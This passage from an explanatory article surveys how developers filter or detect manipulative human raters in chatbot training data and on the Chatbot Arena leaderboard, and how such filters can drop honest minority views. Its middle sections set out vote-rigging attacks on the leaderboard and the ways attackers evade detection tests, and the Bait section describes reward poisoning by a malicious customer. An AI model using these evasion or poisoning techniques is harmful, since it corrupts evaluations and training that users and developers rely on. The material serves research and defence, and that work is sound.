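If user 2 calls the same message unsafe, the probability rises to about 97%, because user 2's labels are usually wrong in a predictable way. Ilagan therefore wants to keep trolls who lie consistently, since their labels are as useful as a helper's once the method has learned to reverse them.

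The labels alone don't show which group is safe. If A were the unsafe group, user 1 would be the troll and user 2 the helper. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe, reasoning that any decent chatbot produces safe messages more than half the time. Unlike Meta's method, which relies on the users being honest, Ilagan's therefore relies on the chatbot being decent.

Ilagan tested latent class analysis on 200 messages, each labelled by five of 50 simulated users. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always did better than a majority vote. When the same share of trolls labelled messages at random, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote, because the trolls' labels had no consistent pattern. Ilagan lacked the computing resources to compare the method directly with Meta's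 filters, so the filters' weakness against a troll majority is a well-founded prediction that has not been tested.

More recent research confirms that modelling individual raters is most useful when many of them are unreliable. In an experiment in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), researchers scrambled all the labels from up to half of the annotators. The models they tested estimate each annotator's ability and each item's difficulty, and their advantage over majority voting grew with the number of adversaries. With few adversaries, an older method closely related to latent class analysis did better.

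A chatbot company would find Ilagan's method difficult to use. It needs several labels for each message, but usually only one person rates an answer from a live chatbot. The company could show the same answer to other people, but Ilagan acknowledges that this would raise privacy concerns if the answer came from a private conversation. The method also requires each user to have given both kinds of label, so it would have to leave out anyone who votes down every answer, as a person with an agenda may do.

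### Trusted labels and planted answers

Two methods from late 2026 use something the developer already knows instead of relying on the crowd. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small set of trusted labels, which might come from experts or repeated checks. Pan, Yang and colleagues used 5% of their training data as the trusted set and added simulated errors to the rest.

For each answer, CleanRM estimates the probability that a good answer would get a negative label (μ) and the probability that a bad one would get a positive label (ν). It adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar answers. Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3 for one kind of answer, and 60% of the labels are positive. The corrected share of good answers is (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.3), or 50%. The reward model then trains on all the data, using a formula that allows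 for these errors.

On a dataset about harmful answers, a reward model trained on the uncorrected labels explained 65% of the variation in the true ones. CleanRM raised this to 80%, compared with 77% for the best other method tested. But Pan and colleagues simulated errors that depended on the answer, not on the rater, so they did not test CleanRM against a campaign. CleanRM also requires μ and ν to add up to less than 1, which they would not if most raters reversed their votes on a subject. A random 5% of the data may also contain no trusted labels about the small company or local official a campaign targets.

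Bait, the other method, tests the source of the feedback directly. It is meant for services that train a model for a customer, using scores from software that the customer provides. A malicious customer could supply software that rewards harmful answers. In *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), the service mixed deliberately harmful answers with those from the model being trained, by default six in a group of 24, without revealing which were which. If the harmful answers scored at least as high on average as the others, the service reversed all the scores in the group, so that the model learned to avoid what the customer was rewarding.

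In the main experiment, a fifth of the tasks were harmful. Training without Bait left the model with a harmfulness score of 28.6, while Bait kept it at 6.8, about where it had been before training. The model also learned its legitimate task, an arithmetic game, at least as well as before. Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups with harmful scoring. False positives, meaning honest scores that Bait flagged, reached 75% early in training. They did little damage because the untrained model was failing nearly every task, so its scores were nearly all zeros, and reversing a group of zeros has no effect. When Huang and colleagues simulated a customer who knew about the test and tried to evade it, Bait missed up to about 30% of the harmful groups, but the final model was not significantly more harmful.

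Developers could adapt the idea to human raters by occasionally showing them an answer known to be bad. This would be easiest with paid annotators, who rate many answers and can agree to such checks in advance. Most chatbot users vote too rarely for developers to learn much about them from a few planted answers, and a company could not reasonably show its customers dangerous advice to test their honesty.

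### Checkable answers and political judgements

Each of these methods needs a way to establish which answers are right. This is often possible for "unsafe" labels, because the developer can write a rule and other people can check whether a message breaks it. Coyne cites DeepMind researchers who asked annotators whether an answer violated rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". He takes this wording as a sign that the annotators were detecting something objective. If someone repeatedly marks explicit threats as safe, a developer can show that the labels are wrong without asking about the person's opinions.

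Even safety labels are only partly checkable, because people disagree about borderline cases. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Methods that assume one true label can also misclassify a minority's legitimate disagreement as incompetence, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports from a study of safety ratings.

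Political judgements often have no correct answer. Suppose three quarters of users approve of answers that praise rent control and one quarter disapprove, all of them sincerely. A classifier trained on their votes would give such an answer a 75% chance of approval. In Meta's soft score, f would be 0.75 for each supporter's vote and 0.25 for each opponent's. If the opponents had voted only on this subject, their records would also average 0.25, and a threshold of 0.5 would delete all their votes. Only approving votes would remain, so the chatbot would learn as if users agreed unanimously.

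Latent class analysis would not solve this problem. It would find two groups of users who consistently disagree, but it would need an assumption about which group is right, and rent control has no assumption comparable to "most messages are safe". Using trusted labels would only shift the decision to whoever wrote them. Pan and colleagues illustrate CleanRM with two reasonable answers, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They stipulate that the true preference is for practical help, so raters who prefer sympathy count as a source of error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate each annotator's reliability, likewise assumes that "a latent true preference exists", even on controversial topics.

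A developer can check the factual parts of a political answer, such as the date of a vote, but raters who pass that check may still lie about which answer is better. Anthropic's researchers took a more permissive approach in an early RLHF project that Coyne describes. They did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a small number whose work was very poor, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one checked more thoroughly.

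## Spotting rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

A developer can check whether a rater votes the way other people do, even when nobody can say which answer is right. The best public evidence on this approach comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, the site opened under that name in May 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and has been called Arena since early 2026.

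A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote. It ranks models using the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model, but scores each model as a whole instead of each answer. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. Arena also shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models, so visitors can affect training as well as the ranking.

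A high rank is good publicity, and the ranking is now a large business. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

Voters cannot easily favour a model if they don't know which one wrote an answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that this protection is weak. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time. The site discards votes when an answer contains a model's name, so the researchers collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words the models used. With the best prompts, it recognised most models with over 95% accuracy.

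They then simulated an attack using records of about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted for a chosen model whenever the classifier recognised it and otherwise did not vote. Moving the fifth-ranked model up one place took 322 votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. But with 129 models on the site, the chosen one appeared in only about 1.5% of comparisons, so the attacker had to enter 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes. Lower in the ranking, where models had fewer votes, 381 votes lifted the last-placed model four places.

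*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also help their model by voting on comparisons between two other models, because the formula fits all the scores together. Voting against a close rival lowers the rival's score. Voting for a model that the attacker's model has often beaten makes those earlier wins count for more. In simulation, 20,000 rigged votes, just over 1% of the total, raised the attacker's model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included it. The model rose five or six places even when it never appeared in the comparisons the attacker voted on.

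Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst places a model could hold given the statistical uncertainty. Small gains in rank may mean little because they can fall within that spread, but a gain of ten places is harder to dismiss.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) later tested how the attack scales, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes, and 10,000 could raise one by up to 20 places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, so the same small gains there might take up to 100,000 rigged votes. The share of rigged votes therefore matters most in a ranking, whereas the number mattered more in the experiments with planted documents.

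Fleisig and colleagues also changed models' rankings using only honest votes. Their attacker found a language in which a model did better than its rivals and entered prompts only in that language. Prompts in Hungarian lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th. A political campaign could do something similar if its members flooded a chatbot with questions whose answers they already liked and rated each answer honestly.

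### Comparing one voter with the rest

The site's creators proposed a test for suspicious voters before either rigging study appeared. The test, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), compares each new vote with past votes on the same two models. Suppose 99 people have voted on a pair and 19 of them chose the second model. If a new voter also chooses the second, the vote gets a p-value of (1 + 19) / (99 + 1), or 0.2, meaning about a fifth of votes on this pair are for the second model. In the published formula, a vote for the first model gets a p-value of 1, so it never raises suspicion.

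One such vote means nothing, so the test combines a voter's p-values into a single number:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

Here j is the number of votes so far. For an ordinary voter, M should roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, which gives the probability of M reaching any particular value by chance. The site checks M at five random moments during the voter's first 100 votes, so that an attacker cannot behave well just before a check. If the site accepts a 10% overall risk of wrongly flagging an ordinary voter, it allows a 2% risk at each check.

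A voter who has made ten choices, each with a p-value of 0.2, has an M of 32.2, below the limit of 35.0 for ten votes. After twenty such choices, M is 64.4, above the limit of 60.4, so the site flags the voter.

Chiang and colleagues tried this test on 25 normal users and 25 they had hand-picked for entering nonsense or repeating themselves, such as typing "hi" 100 times. It caught 13 of the 25 bad users and wrongly flagged one normal user. A careful attacker would be harder to catch than these bad users.

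Huang, Nasr and colleagues designed a version that counts unexpected votes in both directions. It estimates how likely an ordinary voter would be to make each of the user's choices, multiplies these probabilities to get L, and computes T = −2 ln L. If 80% of people prefer one model to another, a vote for the favourite adds 0.4 to T and a vote for the other adds 3.2. The site then simulates many ordinary voters and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high.

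This caught attackers who voted at random whenever their model was absent. It failed against those who looked up the public ranking and voted for the higher-placed model, as most people would. The researchers' solution was to publish slightly false scores, so that the votes of an attacker who copied them would fit the false ranking better than the true one. Adding more noise made these attackers easier to detect but the public ranking less accurate.

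### Defences and ways around them

Min and colleagues tried this likelihood test and two simpler defences against their own attack. One of the simpler defences suspended anyone who gave the same response many times in a row. Even with a limit of 100 repeats, it removed 80% of the gain made by an attacker who abstained whenever the chosen model was absent. Such an attacker can get around the rule by voting at random instead of abstaining.

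The likelihood test caught one version of the attack until the attackers made about 20% of the votes look normal. The detection rate then fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Another version, which relied only on the public scores, was hard to detect even without any disguise.

The last defence deleted individual votes against models that were strongly favoured to win, regardless of who cast them. At the strictest setting, it deleted votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning. The attack still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten. Like Meta's soft score, this filter can delete the votes of an honest minority.

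Since determined attackers can avoid detection, Huang, Nasr and colleagues put more emphasis on making attacks expensive. They estimated that on a site with no defences, an attacker's main cost would be about $440 to train the classifier. If the site rejected repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost about $2.20, so the 206,000 prompts in the earlier example would cost around $450,000. If the site also limited each account to 100 prompts, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, which would be harder to get if logins were tied to phone numbers. These defences would not stop someone who can pay large numbers of real people to vote.

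The site had bot detection and some limits before these studies, and its developers worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues on further protections. They said in early 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. That July, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of votes. It also began using a language model to find prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. In September 2025 it started removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". The announcement described these users as people who vote arbitrarily, but did not give the test or the number of users affected.

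Removing careless voters is worthwhile in itself. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) found that if 10% of votes are poor, whether from apathy or malice, models can move by up to five places. But when Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely moved, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This suggests that there was little rigging of the kind these filters can find.

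Arena had started turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that voters in these favoured the answer on the left. In May 2026, it corrected for this without removing any voters, by adding a term to the ranking formula that estimates the bias and subtracts it. A developer could correct for a known tendency among raters in the same way, provided that the tendency is a bias and not an opinion.

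Some distortions don't come from voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to make public. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

### Applying the test to a topic

A chatbot developer can use the same idea to look for raters with an agenda, by counting votes on a topic instead of votes for a model. Suppose that users normally vote down 20% of answers about vaccines, and one rater has voted down 40 out of 50. An ordinary rater would be expected to vote down 50 × 0.2, or 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far such counts usually stray from the average, is

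√(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.83

The rater's 40 negative votes are therefore (40 − 10) / 2.83, or about 10.6, standard deviations above the expected 10. If each vote had an independent 20% chance of being negative, the probability of at least 40 negative votes would be less than one in a billion billion.

Chance cannot explain this record, but a harsh rater might vote down 80% of answers on every subject, so the developer also has to check the rater's votes on other subjects. If only 18% of those are negative, the pattern is linked to the topic.

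The comparison is also unfair if the 50 answers came from a worse version of the chatbot, or were in a language it handles badly, because other users would have voted many of them down too. The normal rate can change over time as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, reports that people's standards have risen, so a developer who used old votes as the baseline would classify too many raters as harsh.

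A developer who checks every rater on every topic will also get many false alarms by chance. With 100,000 raters and 50 topics, that is 5 million checks, so a cut-off that wrongly flags ordinary raters 1% of the time would produce about 50,000 false alarms. This is a reason to require a very large deviation before flagging a rater, as in the example.

Even then, the test cannot show that the rater is insincere. It assumes all ordinary raters have the same 20% chance of disliking an answer, which is rarely true on a disputed subject. Suppose a tenth of users distrust official advice on vaccines and vote down 80% of the answers, while everyone else votes down about 13%. The overall rate is still 20%. The retired nurse who votes down 40 out of 50 is 10.6 standard deviations from the average user, but typical of the people who share her view. A paid voter or somebody with a grudge could produce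 the same numbers.

The test can also miss someone who asks only questions that suit a cause, like the attacker who wrote prompts in Hungarian, because that person may vote on every answer just as others would.

### Signs that accounts are working together

Other metadata can show whether a group of accounts has a shared plan or a single owner. Real users do rig votes on smaller sites. In *Preventing cheating*, dylanebert reports that 3D Arena, a similar site for models that generate 3D objects, began requiring voters to log in, then found some users trying to skew votes against certain models and stopped counting their votes.

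A sudden burst of votes on one topic is the easiest sign of rigging to notice. It may also be the easiest to misread, because real events make many people act at once, as with waves of game reviews on Steam. Chiang and colleagues saw votes on Chatbot Arena jump whenever the site added models or updated the ranking. A group rigging votes can also avoid a burst by asking its members to spread their votes over several weeks.

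Two accounts repeatedly voting at the same times is stronger evidence of rigging than a single burst of votes. Suppose that two accounts each vote in 20 of the 720 hours in a month. If they chose their hours at random, they would share about 0.6 hours on average (20 × 20 / 720), so sharing 15 would be remarkable. But if both people use the chatbot only between 6 and 11 in the evening, they have just 150 hours to choose from, and the expected overlap rises to 2.7. As with votes on vaccines, the result depends on choosing the right group for comparison.

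New accounts deserve some suspicion because a person who wants fifty votes usually has to create fifty accounts. TTS Arena, a site that compares computer-generated voices, requires voters to have an account at least 30 days old, according to its *Voting* page. This prevents people from rigging a vote with newly created accounts, but they can still create accounts a month ahead or buy old ones. It also excludes honest newcomers, who may be especially numerous after a service has been in the news.

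Shared devices and internet addresses can be signs that one person is behind several accounts. An address is weaker evidence than a device, since a university, an office or a mobile network may give the same one to hundreds of people. The early test on Chatbot Arena treated each address as a user, so it could have counted a whole department as one unusual voter. People in a family or at a library may also share a device. One person can also look like several unrelated people by using a few phones and a service that hides internet addresses.

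Identical comments suggest copying, but most chatbot votes have no comment, so the developer may have to compare prompts instead. Many prompts are repeated innocently, because people greet chatbots in the same few words and try the same famous riddles. This is one reason Arena limits how many votes it keeps on its most common prompts and does not ban the people who wrote them. Sincere members of a campaign may also paste a suggested text because they agree with it. The absence of copied wording is only weak evidence that votes are honest, because a manipulator can have a language model rewrite the text for each account.

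Evidence of rigging is strongest when several signs point to the same accounts. If thirty accounts opened in the same week, share two devices and always vote within minutes of one another, one person probably controls them, and the developer can remove the duplicates without judging anybody's views. Thirty long-standing accounts on separate devices that vote the same way on the same evening may belong to different people who saw the same message in a group chat. Fleisig and colleagues note that rigging remains hard to detect when a group shares the work or each member manipulates only some votes.

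### Why most flagged raters may be innocent

A test that is rarely wrong about any one person can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 raters, 1% of whom are manipulators, and a test catches 90% of the manipulators but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 900 manipulators and 1,980 honest raters.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
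| Manipulators | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sincere raters | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 flagged raters are manipulators, so the precision is 31%. More than two thirds of the people the developer would exclude have done nothing wrong. This happens because there are so many sincere raters that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the manipulators.

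Chiang and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena looked much better, with 13 of 14 flags correct, because half of the users they tested were bad. It caught 52% of the bad users and wrongly flagged one of the 25 normal users, or 4%. At the same rates, a site with 100,000 users, 1% of them bad, would get 520 correct flags and 3,960 wrong ones, a precision of about 12%. The 4% false-positive rate is very uncertain because it is based on one flagged user, but the calculation shows why a developer cannot rely on a precision figure from a balanced test.

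Requiring a second sign of manipulation can make exclusions much more precise. In the first example, suppose the developer excludes a flagged rater only if the account also shares a device with another flagged account, and that this is true of 60% of manipulators but 1% of sincere raters. The developer would then exclude about 540 of the 900 flagged manipulators and only about 20 of the 1,980 flagged sincere raters, so precision would rise to 96%. However, about 460 of the original 1,000 manipulators would escape exclusion.

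This assumes that the two signs are unrelated among sincere raters. If the first test mostly flags sincere people with an unusual view, and many of them belong to the same families or attend the same college, far more than 1% of those flagged may share a device. The second sign would then wrongly count as further evidence against them.

The share of manipulators also varies by subject. Among 1,000 people who rate answers about a small company, 300 might be part of a campaign. At the same error rates, the test would flag 270 of them and 14 sincere raters, a precision of 95%. But the error rates would probably change, because the campaign's votes would be included in the normal rate for that company. If the 300 campaigners voted down 80% of the answers and the other 700 raters voted down 20%, the average would be 38%, and the campaigners would stand out much less. The developer would need a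 baseline from before the campaign or from raters it had recruited itself.

Wrong flags may also be concentrated in one group. The 1,980 sincere raters are 2% of the total, but if they all came from a group of 5,000 people with the same unpopular opinion, the developer would have excluded 40% of that group.

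## What rater filters remove from AI safety datasets

Safety datasets make it possible to check whether a filter mostly catches people with unpopular opinions. They contain judgements, usually by paid raters, about whether a message or answer is harmful, and developers use them to train and test models. The people who compile them often delete the ratings of spammers, who click through the task without doing it properly, usually to earn money faster.

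Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked for datasets that kept spammers' ratings and recorded which raters were spammers. They could use only two of the 22 candidates. For most of the others, the creators had never identified spammers or no longer had their ratings.

One of the two is DICES-350, in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. Its creators labelled 19 of the raters (15%) as spammers. The other is a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, answered 16 questions about their experience of such work on a seven-point scale. The researchers labelled 40 of them (19%) as spammers. The survey isn't about safety, but people can clearly give different sincere answers to its questions. Both sets of labels were based on manual checks, attention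 tests and metadata as well as the ratings themselves, and some may be wrong.

These spammers had no known agenda, but a developer might well use the same filters against a campaign and risk removing the same honest dissenters.

### Three ways to score a rater

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three established methods that need only the ratings. Each method scores every rater, and the developer then removes those with the lowest scores.

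MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, assumes that every item has one true answer. A rater gives that answer with probability θ, called the rater's competence, and otherwise answers out of habit, without regard to the item. For example, a rater with a competence of 0.6 whose habit is to say "safe" 90% of the time will say "safe" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 if the item is safe, and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 if it is unsafe. MACE estimates the true answers, competences and habits together by searching for the combination that makes the actual ratings most probable. Raters who often differ from the inferred answers end up with a low competence. Unlike latent class analysis, MACE cannot use the ratings of a troll who reliably reverses every answer, because it assumes that habitual answers are unrelated to the truth.

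CrowdTruth makes some allowance for ambiguous items. It multiplies two measures of agreement:

rater quality = agreement with the crowd's combined answers × agreement with other individual raters

Items that raters disagree on count for less in both measures, and agreement with a low-quality rater counts for less in the second. Rater quality and item clarity depend on each other, so the method recalculates both until the values stabilize. A rater's quality is the product of their two scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.7 give a quality of 0.56.

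Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.6. To use kappa as a filter, the developer averages each rater's kappas with all the other raters. All three methods therefore lower a rater's score for disagreeing with others, though CrowdTruth lowers it less when the item is ambiguous.

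### What the filters did to the two datasets

Removing nobody from DICES-350 would classify 85% of the raters correctly, since 104 of the 123 were not spammers. MACE and kappa were more accurate than that only when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best when they removed the lowest-scoring 2–4%. That is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers stayed in the data. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. On the Mechanical Turk survey, none of the three methods ever did better than removing nobody.

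Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues also compared each item's average rating after filtering with its average among non-spammers. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of the raters, its averages moved further from the non-spammers' averages. CrowdTruth distorted DICES-350 fastest. All three methods generally made opinions look more uniform than they were. Even a developer who knew that 15% of the DICES-350 raters were spammers, and removed the lowest-scoring 15%, would have identified spammers less accurately than one who removed no one.

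The filters failed partly because most spammers' answers looked like everybody else's. A minority stood out because they kept giving the same answer, which made them less random than honest raters. The methods are based on the assumption that spammers are more random. The researchers measured randomness by each rater's entropy, which is higher when a person's answers are harder to predict, and the spammers who stood out had especially low entropy. On the DICES-350 scale, somebody who uses all three points equally often has an entropy of 1.58 bits, and somebody who always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero.

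Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing the real spammers with simulated ones. When the simulated spammers answered at random, all three filters detected them fairly well. When they always gave the most common answer in the dataset, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets because the spammers often agreed with the other raters. MACE detected every such spammer in DICES-350 but failed on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so MACE treated that answer as correct and rated the spammers as highly competent.

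Filtering out raters with low entropy, meaning those who give nearly the same answer every time, would work reasonably well on DICES-350, where everybody rated the same 350 items and no attentive person would give them all the same answer. It would work badly on chatbot votes about one subject, because a retired nurse who sincerely votes down nearly every answer about vaccines also has very low entropy on that subject.

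Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues recommend adding test questions with an indisputable answer and evidence from outside the ratings, such as the time a person spends on each item. They expect filters that use metadata to do better, but did not test any. The 5% limit is only a rough guide because it is based on two datasets. It will depend on how many spammers there are and how much honest raters disagree.

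### How an honest minority disappears

Filters based on agreement between raters can make a divided opinion look unanimous. Suppose 80 of 100 honest raters call an answer about buying a gun harmless and 20 call it harmful. Each of the 80 agrees with 79 of the other 99 raters, or about 80%, while each of the 20 agrees with only 19, or about 19%. A filter that removes everyone who agrees with fewer than half of the others would remove all 20. A filter that removes only five of the raters with the lowest agreement would take all five from the minority, reducing its share from 20% to about 16%.

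Real filters use many questions, and honest people usually agree on most of them. This protects a minority from a fixed cut-off, but not from a filter that removes a set share of the raters. Suppose the same 100 people rate 100 answers. They all agree that 85 are harmless and five are harmful, but 20 of them consider the remaining ten harmful and 80 don't. A lazy rater then joins them and marks everything harmless. On average, a member of the majority agrees with the other raters 98% of the time, the lazy rater 93%, and a member of the minority 92%. The filter would remove all 20 honest dissenters before the lazy rater. Kappa was no more accurate than CrowdTruth on simulated spammers who always gave the popular answer, although its correction for chance should expose them.

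Filtering out the minority of raters who disagree also changes what a reward model learns. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 80% of raters prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer should score about 1.4 points higher. If all the remaining raters agree, no finite gap fits the data perfectly, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it.

Paid raters may also change their answers when they are judged by their agreement with others. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers commonly treat disagreement as noise, and that workers often give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. If raters did this, some of the 20 dissenters would vote with the majority, and those who still gave their own opinion would look even more unusual.

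### Raters who disagree with themselves

A developer can check whether each person's ratings are consistent, instead of comparing raters with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Its creators deliberately included prompts that divide people, and found that some of the disagreement was systematic and depended on raters' education and their experience of toxic behaviour.

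Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect among the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. A ratio of 0.5 means the person's ratings vary half as much within the theme as in a random selection. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes little difference, which the researchers take as a sign that the person has no settled opinion.

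The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100, so removing them makes a dataset stricter. To see whether this would change majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and used 50 as the cut-off for calling a prompt harmful. In this test, 18.6% of verdicts changed.

The published figure of 18.7% for verdicts changed by removing inconsistent raters is probably too high. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues compare panels drawn from all the raters with panels drawn from each half. Out of 150 prompts, the verdict changed for 17 when they used only the consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. The published figure seems to add the two comparisons together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11.3%.

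Even the lower figure is large enough to matter, because many safety datasets have only a few raters per item. But it comes from prompts chosen to cause disagreement, where small changes to a panel easily change the majority verdict, so the effect on ordinary prompts should be smaller. We also can't tell from it which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

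A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean that a rater is careless. A thoughtful rater might give a mild question about drugs a score of 10 and a dangerous one a score of 90, which counts as high variation within a theme. Someone with an agenda who gives every prompt about drugs 100 would pass this test easily, because having no variation produces the best possible ratio.

The researchers' comparison of near-identical prompts is better evidence of unreliable ratings. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of it. In another dataset, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such people may simply have no real opinion, rather than be lying or dissenting. Political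 scientists call an answer given without a real opinion a "non-attitude", and a developer loses little by dropping it.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each paid rater 5–8% of the items twice to find inconsistent answers. This would catch people who answer at random, but not a campaigner, who would give the same answer both times. Raters' politics and demographics explained very little of the inconsistency, so there is no sign that this filter would single out a political group. It would still remove lenient ratings more often than strict ones.

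### Raters' politics

Filters based on agreement are more likely to remove raters from one political side, because people's politics affect some of their ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts related to gender. Conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping. Toxicity ratings differed more by sex, with men rating the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

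Politics can also affect judgements of toxicity. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A filter that removes raters who disagree with the majority could exclude conservatives for this difference alone if they were a minority, or exclude the raters who had noticed the abuse if conservatives were the majority.

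Raters' politics matter much less when the task is to report what a text says. In van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues' *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025), about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States read statements attributed to political parties and identified the party's position. When the wording was clear, such as a call to make immigration harder, people ideologically far from the party did about as well as its sympathisers. When the wording was vague, such as a remark that many immigrants were arriving, ideology had small effects that differed between the two countries. Hiding the party's name did not reliably reduce these effects.

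This is another reason to ask raters, where possible, about narrow rules such as DeepMind's rule against financial advice. But developers also want to know which answers people prefer, and rewording the question won't make liberals and conservatives prefer the same ones.

### From the ratings to the trained model

A viewpoint missing from the ratings matters most if its absence changes the chatbot. The closest evidence comes from Ali and colleagues, who trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. They used seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and an equal number of ratings from each group in a comparison. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored about five percentage points higher on it than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The scores came from another language model, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

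The difference is modest, but it shows that raters' viewpoints can persist through training. It also roughly indicates the largest change to expect in this setting, since each model learned from only one political side. A filter that removed some conservatives from a mixed group would presumably have a smaller effect.

Ali and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer discards disagreement among raters. Each answer had about three toxicity ratings. The researchers combined these ratings in five ways, trained models on each version, and compared the models' toxicity before and after this training.

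| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement did badly, perhaps because it left so little data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so only about 260 would have remained. The amount of data explains the majority voting result less well, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Averaging probably did better than majority voting because dissenting ratings still affect an average, whereas a majority vote ignores them.

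These experiments removed individual ratings or compared whole groups, and did not use MACE or any other rater filter. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues showed that filters remove honest people who disagree, and Ali and colleagues showed that models trained on different people's ratings behave differently. Together, these findings suggest that a filter can suppress a viewpoint in a deployed model, but neither study followed the same raters from the filter to the finished model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

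Any such loss would add to existing imbalances. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) studied seven openly available reward models using 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every possible answer to each question, then converted the scores into percentages. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

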